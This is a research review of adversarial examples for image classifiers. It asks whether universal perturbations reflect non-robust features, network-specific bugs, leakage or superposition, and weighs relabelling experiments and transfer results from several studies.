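VGG19's perturbation makes VGG19 label three quarters of the images "sea lion". GoogLeNet was trained on the same ImageNet photographs, but with this perturbation it gives that label to only 0.02% of the images, less than the 0.1% expected if its 1,000 labels were spread evenly. VGG16 and VGG19, which have nearly the same design and differ mainly in depth, are exceptions to this mismatch between networks. The logits for their perturbations also had correlations of 0.48 and 0.55, compared with at most 0.36 for any other pair. A network's design therefore seems to strongly affect which pattern it labels "sea lion".

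These results cover only one target class, and the ratios may understate what the networks share. A perturbation could greatly raise GoogLeNet's score for "sea lion" while one of the other 999 classes still scores higher. Earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues also found that targeted image-dependent perturbations transfer poorly between network families. The near-zero ratios alone therefore do not show that universal perturbations contain less shared signal. The direct comparison by Park and colleagues is better evidence for that.

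Universal perturbations' reputation for transferring well comes from untargeted results. The same "sea lion" perturbations changed between 35% and 60% of labels on networks from other families. Lee and colleagues made untargeted perturbations on GoogLeNet that changed an average of 70.1% of labels on other networks. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single perturbation that disrupts several independently trained models for analysing tissue images, and concludes that the models have come to represent tissue in similar ways.

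A changed label shows only that the perturbation disrupted the network's prediction. Procedural noise also fools many networks, usually without a strongly dominant label. The pathology perturbation was optimised to make a model's features as different as possible from the originals, with no target class. These results suggest that networks share sensitivities, perhaps to certain fine textures, but they are weak evidence that networks share a feature of any particular class.

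### Strong in the network, weak in the data

A targeted universal perturbation can make a network assign its target class to most photographs, yet a new network trained with it may learn little about that class. The perturbation is then a weak feature of the data despite its strong effect on the first network. This can happen because the search for a perturbation maximises only that network's response and does not require the pattern to help classify real images.

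For example, suppose a network tells birds from dogs by adding up 100 independent cues. Each cue averages +0.1 for birds and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. One cue is right 54% of the time, but the sum of all 100 is right 84% of the time.

Now suppose that four of the 100 cues are easy to change in every photograph, and the rest are easy to change only in some. Image-dependent perturbations can use different cues in different photographs, so across the dataset all 100 become linked to the new labels. A new network trained on that dataset can learn every cue and reach 84% accuracy on real images. A universal perturbation has to rely on the four cues that are easy to change in every photograph. If it changes them enough, it fools the original network just as reliably, but a new network can learn only those four cues and will be right about 58% of the time on real images.

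This would explain why universal perturbations are powerful but uninformative. It doesn't fully explain the 17-point loss when only two images share a perturbation, because the perturbations for different pairs could still contain different cues.

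## Does the non-robust-features account survive its critics, and does it cover universal perturbations?

The main evidence for non-robust features is the relabelling experiment, in which a new network learns real classes from mislabelled, perturbed images. Since 2019, critics have proposed other explanations for this result and built adversarial examples for which the experiment fails. Almost all of these critics used image-dependent perturbations. Among the studies discussed here, only Park and colleagues tested universal perturbations, so we can only infer what the other studies imply for them.

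### What the account claims

Part of the dispute came from reading the account as a stronger claim than it is. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) contrasts attacks that reverse useful patterns with attacks that exploit bugs. A bug is a network's reliance on a pattern that doesn't help predict the classes of new images. This reliance can result from overfitting, for example, and better training could remove it.

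The non-robust-features account holds that standard attacks reverse useful patterns, but it doesn't rule out bugs. It also doesn't attribute the vulnerability to the data alone, because a fragile pattern does no harm unless the network learns it.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built bugs deliberately. An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class and may pick up real features of that class on the way. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, for instance, so an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" might make the picture slightly bluer. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten extra ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, and searched for a perturbed image x that minimises

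L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten extra networks

Here f is the attacked network, f₁ to f₁₀ are the ten extra networks, t is the target label, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The search pushes f towards predicting "plane" while keeping the other ten networks predicting "dog".

With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded on f 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained ResNet18 gave the target label only 0.8% of the time. An ordinary attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on f and 52.1% of the time on the new network.

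Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, giving every image the label of the next class in the list. A network trained on images with ordinary perturbations reached 23.7% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. The network trained on images with the deliberate bugs reached only 2.5%, below the 10% expected by chance, because it had learned from the visible objects and gave most test images the next class's label.

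Engstrom and colleagues accept that these perturbations are bugs. They add that the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, because the new network learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable to small changes even when the data allow a robust classifier. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when a ResNet18 was trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on nearly all test images. Stopping the training early gave a robust network.

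Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. Suppose the value of a robust, useful measurement is changed only for images that never occur in the data. The measurement is still just as useful on real images, but a small perturbation can now reverse it, so it counts as non-robust although the data contain no fragile pattern. Engstrom and colleagues concede, in reply to a similar example, that their definition allows such cases. They argue that the relabelling experiment excludes them, because an attack on such a measurement would alter only its useless part, and a network trained on the altered images would not generalise.

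### Do universal perturbations behave like bugs?

Universal perturbations transfer less well than image-dependent ones, which makes them look somewhat like Nakkiran's bugs. The relabelling results are more informative. The table includes the replication of Nakkiran's experiment that *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) reports. Chance accuracy is 10% in every row.

| Perturbations in the training set | Images | Random targets | Fixed targets |
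|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image-dependent | CIFAR-10 | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Bugs made by Nakkiran's method | CIFAR-10 | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Universal, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | Ten-class ImageNet | 26.5% | 19.1% |

Universal perturbations fall between the other two kinds, and with fixed targets their results are clearly above chance. A pure bug should not produce that result. However, the gap between 19.1% and 7.8% somewhat overstates the difference. A universal pattern repeats across many training images, so a new network may learn to rely on it and ignore the objects. On clean test images, such a network would guess more or less at random and score about 10%, whereas one that had learned the misleading objects would score lower. Results for universal perturbations should therefore be compared with 10%.

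Poor transfer can also mean different things. Nakkiran's perturbations failed on networks with the same design but different starting weights. The universal "sea lion" patterns failed to transfer between different families of network but partly transferred from VGG19 to VGG16, so the two must share some of what makes the patterns work.

The January paper also measures how common bugs are among ordinary image-dependent attacks. For each attacked network, the researchers trained four more from different starting weights and averaged their predicted probabilities. They measured how far a perturbation moved this average and divided that by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the perturbation affects the other networks about as much as a real change of class would, while a score near 0 means it affects only the attacked network. The table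 gives the share of successful attacks on ResNet50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs are common only among very small perturbations. Sharpness-aware training, which favors weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, removes many bugs but doesn't protect the features that the networks share. Altering those features took an average ℓ2 change of 0.38 after standard or sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. So bugs and non-robust features appear to be separate weaknesses.

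Almost none of these image-dependent attacks were bugs at a budget of 8 or 10 brightness levels, which is the usual budget for universal perturbations. This is encouraging for the non-robust-features account, but the researchers did not score any universal perturbations, and searching for one pattern that works on every image may produce something different.

The score would also need care with untargeted perturbations, because it rises whenever the other networks' outputs change. Procedural noise disrupts many networks, so it could score highly without containing anything that predicts a class. For a universal perturbation, one would also have to check that the other networks' predictions shift towards the same label.

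Another of the paper's tests fits universal perturbations better. The researchers flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the perturbed images, as they had with the training images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while the deliberate bugs kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the original label 85.7% of the time. Universal perturbations keep some of their effect when Park and colleagues shift them across a photograph, so they should also keep some when pattern and photograph shift together. In this respect they resemble the ordinary examples more than the bugs.

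### Could visible features explain the learning?

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much of the relabelling result comes from leakage, the faint traces of robust features in the perturbed images. Engstrom and colleagues' reply gives an example in which a robust measurement is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. With random targets, half the images labelled "cat" are cats, now at 1.1, and half are dogs, now at −0.9. Their average is 0.1, while images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network can learn the right association from that small difference, even though the perturbation didn't change the sign of any image's measurement.

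With fixed targets, every image labelled "cat" might be a dog, at −0.9, so leakage cannot help.

Goh took ten features from a linear CIFAR-10 classifier that was provably robust to small changes, and trained a new linear classifier on these features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images with random targets and 6.8%, which is below chance, with fixed targets. Goh concludes that leakage explains part of the random-target result but that the fixed-target result stands. The 23.5% is a lower bound on leakage, since a deep robust network might pick up more. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, which matches Ilyas and colleagues' result for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so leakage accounts for a larger part of the result than Goh's comparison suggests.

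On CIFAR-10, universal perturbations with random targets produced 23.3% accuracy, almost the same accuracy Goh obtained from robust features alone. Goh's figure comes from image-dependent perturbations, so the match may be a coincidence, but leakage of that size could account for the entire CIFAR-10 result. Park and colleagues report checking for leakage only on their ten-class ImageNet images.

### Robust and non-robust features may overlap

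*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are often parts of the same pattern, whereas the leakage debate treats them as separate. For example, a robust feature might respond to a whole dog, and a non-robust one to the texture of its nose. The nose texture is fragile because it is small, but it is still part of the dog. Non-robust features could also respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to dogs, and the question is whether all of them do.

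To find out, Springer and colleagues trained networks on relabelled images, so that mainly non-robust features were useful. They then tested them on images altered to preserve only the features used by an adversarially trained network. If non-robust features were unrelated artefacts, the networks should do no better than chance on these images. The table gives their accuracy, with rows for adversarially trained networks of increasing robustness.

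| Test images | CIFAR-10, random targets | CIFAR-10, fixed targets | Nine-class ImageNet, random targets | Nine-class ImageNet, fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Robust features, ℓ2 limit 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Robust features, ℓ2 limit 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Robust features, ℓ2 limit 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
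| Robust features, ℓ2 limit 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |

The columns with fixed targets matter most because leakage would lower their figures. Those figures are only one to four points above chance on CIFAR-10, which is weak evidence, but about twice the chance level of 11% on ImageNet, which is much stronger evidence.

Entanglement would help explain why universal perturbations contain faint heads and wings, which are pieces of larger, robust patterns. But the universal "bird" pattern is probably not just a faint version of what a robust network detects, because Park and colleagues' adversarially trained network did not respond to it even when they amplified it. A robust network may need more of the bird than its head to classify an image as a bird.

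*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) goes further and proposes that adversarial perturbations in general contain features people can identify, which partly explain why relabelled images teach a network the right classes. This explanation works poorly for universal perturbations. As Park and colleagues fitted the perturbation to more images, its shapes became clearer, but the accuracy of the new network trained on the relabelled images fell.

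Springer and colleagues also found that targeted image-dependent attacks transferred much better when computed on a slightly robust network, trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 1/16, than on an ordinary one. If universal perturbations computed on slightly robust networks also transferred better, that would suggest that their poor transfer comes partly from the choice of source network, not from universality itself.

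### Do non-robust features help outside supervised learning?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only in supervised learning, where a network trains on labels. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help a network that learns without labels. They tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image; and diffusion models, which remove added noise.

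Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 from supervised networks and trained a network on each version with every learning method. They then fitted a linear classifier to the learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with features learned from ordinary images. For the worst method, this ratio was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. Image-dependent attacks also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between learning methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method, much like a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in the training data to trigger a label.

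Part of this result may follow from how they made the images. In the non-robust dataset, a picture labelled "bird" may still look like a dog. A method that learns without labels isn't trained to favour the faint bird pattern over the dog, so its features will mainly describe the dog, which doesn't help predict the label. In the robust dataset, the visible content matches the label. The backdoor comparison is also limited, because a backdoor helps only on images that contain the planted pattern, whereas networks trained on relabelled images classify untouched photographs better than chance.

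The critique therefore leaves the original claim intact if "useful" means only that a feature correlates with the label. It weakens the stronger claim that non-robust features describe objects in a way every learner would discover. Li and colleagues did not run the equivalent tests for universal perturbations, which would be to train self-supervised networks on images carrying the perturbations, or to check whether a pattern made for a supervised network produces the same label on a self-supervised one.

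They also question the claim that robust training images produce robust networks. Ordinary supervised training on a robust version of CIFAR-10 gave only 3.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The January 2026 paper found the same weakness at 8/255, where such a network scored 2.0% and an adversarially trained one 61.6%. Most successful attacks on the weaker network also affected other networks trained in the same way, so they were not bugs. The researchers conclude that robust images still contain non-robust features, as entanglement would predict, and that networks learn them again through ordinary training.

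### What the mathematics supports

Kumano and colleagues proved that simplified networks can learn the right classes from mislabelled, perturbed images, which counters the suspicion that the relabelling result must come from an experimental flaw.

But their theory does not specifically support non-robust features. The blend of training images in their perturbations contains visible shapes at low contrast as well as any fragile detail, so the theory is equally compatible with leakage and with entanglement. Bugs also seem unlikely under the theory, because networks trained on the same data would end up with similar boundaries, but Nakkiran showed that real networks have plenty of them. The proofs therefore support the claim that perturbations can contain class information, but they do not establish what kind.

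### Superposition

More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples arise because a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the activity of a layer. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, so any further features must overlap with others. Storing features this way is called superposition, and it usually does little harm because only a few features are active on any natural image.

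An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. If feature i overlaps with the target feature by εᵢ, and the attacker activates it by δᵢ, the target appears to rise by

δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + … + δₘεₘ

With 50 features that each overlap by 0.1, activating each by only 0.2 raises the target by 1.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, using small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied how often the features were active, which controls how much superposition develops. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate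 for more robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. Whether superposition makes real networks vulnerable remains unproven, because nobody can yet change it directly in them.

The proposal and the non-robust-features account can both be true. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling result by saying that perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts more closely, arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap. In its experiments, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary models did, and the dropped features had overlapped more with others.

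None of this work computed a universal perturbation, but superposition suggests how one could arise. The network's weights fix how features overlap, so the overlaps are the same for every image. A pattern that activates the right features could therefore push most images towards one label, and it would fail on another network that arranges its features differently. DenseNet121 classified one pattern as "safe" and labelled crops of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot", which would fit this explanation.

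Recognisable patterns fit superposition less well. It predicts a jumble of unrelated features, but targeted universal perturbations for "bird" contain birds. A shortage of dimensions in the final layer doesn't explain dominant labels either. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from only 512 dimensions. But VGG16 has one of the strongest dominant labels even though it computes them from 4,096, more than enough to give every class its own direction. Any harmful overlap in VGG16 would have to involve other features or earlier layers.

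### Non-robust features in medical and everyday images

Two other 2026 studies examine how non-robust features affect ordinary performance. In April, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, 2026) ran the relabelling experiment on five collections of small medical images, with image-dependent perturbations of up to 4/255. New networks reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). The experiment used random targets, so leakage may account for some of this accuracy.

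They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. On clean images of the tissue slides, the ordinary network was more accurate, at 88.6% against 76.1%. When the researchers degraded the images with noise, blur, compression and similar changes, the adversarially trained network was more accurate, at 45.8% against 24.9%.

Mouton and colleagues tested no universal perturbations, so their findings may not apply to the ones that fooled Hirano and colleagues' medical classifiers. The dominant diagnoses in that earlier work may have nothing to do with the features that helped in Mouton and colleagues' experiments.

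*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) looked for non-robust features that mislead networks on untouched photographs. It compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, and only the robust network was right on 2,140, or 4.3%. Across six such pairs of networks, the share that only the robust network got right ranged from 4.3% to 5.0%. When fine detail was removed from the 2,140 images, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly.

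They interpret this as fine detail interfering with the correct answer, but some of it may be ordinary disagreement between networks. Any two networks differ on some images, and a network's accuracy on images chosen because it got them wrong starts at zero, so any change can only raise it.

The study did not compute any perturbations, but one of its experiments contrasts usefully with universal ones. The researchers moved the fine detail of a misclassified photograph (waves shorter than about 4.5 pixels) onto a photograph that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network then gave the second photograph the first one's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, close to the 0.1% expected if labels were spread evenly. A universal perturbation can change most labels with fine detail alone, so the optimisation must produce something that works without a matching background, unlike misleading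 texture simply copied from a natural photograph.

### Which readings remain?

Universal perturbations could be a weak subset of non-robust features. The search for a universal perturbation would keep only the features that work on almost any image, such as faint pieces of the target class, and lose the many that depend on the particular image. This reading explains the recognisable shapes and the above-chance accuracy with fixed targets. It less easily explains why GoogLeNet, which learned sea lions from the same photographs as the other networks, almost never gives the label "sea lion" to images carrying patterns made for those networks.

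If the perturbations were artefacts of one network, we would expect that failure to transfer, and superposition could plausibly produce such artefacts. But a new network should learn nothing about real birds and dogs from patterns with no basis in the data, and it learned a little from the patterns in Park and colleagues' study. Park and colleagues studied only targeted perturbations, so the artefact explanation could still be right for some untargeted ones.

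The present results best fit a mixture of bugs and non-robust features. One pattern could combine a faint bird's head, which helps to predict the class in real photographs, with detail that affects only the attacked network. The January paper likewise suggests that image-dependent examples lie on a continuum between bugs and non-robust features. However, this reading can fit almost any result unless someone measures the proportions.

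Nakkiran's method is one way to do that. A researcher could search for a single pattern that makes one network assign the target label to most images while ten other networks still label them correctly. If the pattern worked nearly as well as an ordinary universal perturbation, network-specific detail would be enough to produce the effect. If its targeted fooling ratio were far lower, universal perturbations would have to depend on something the networks share.
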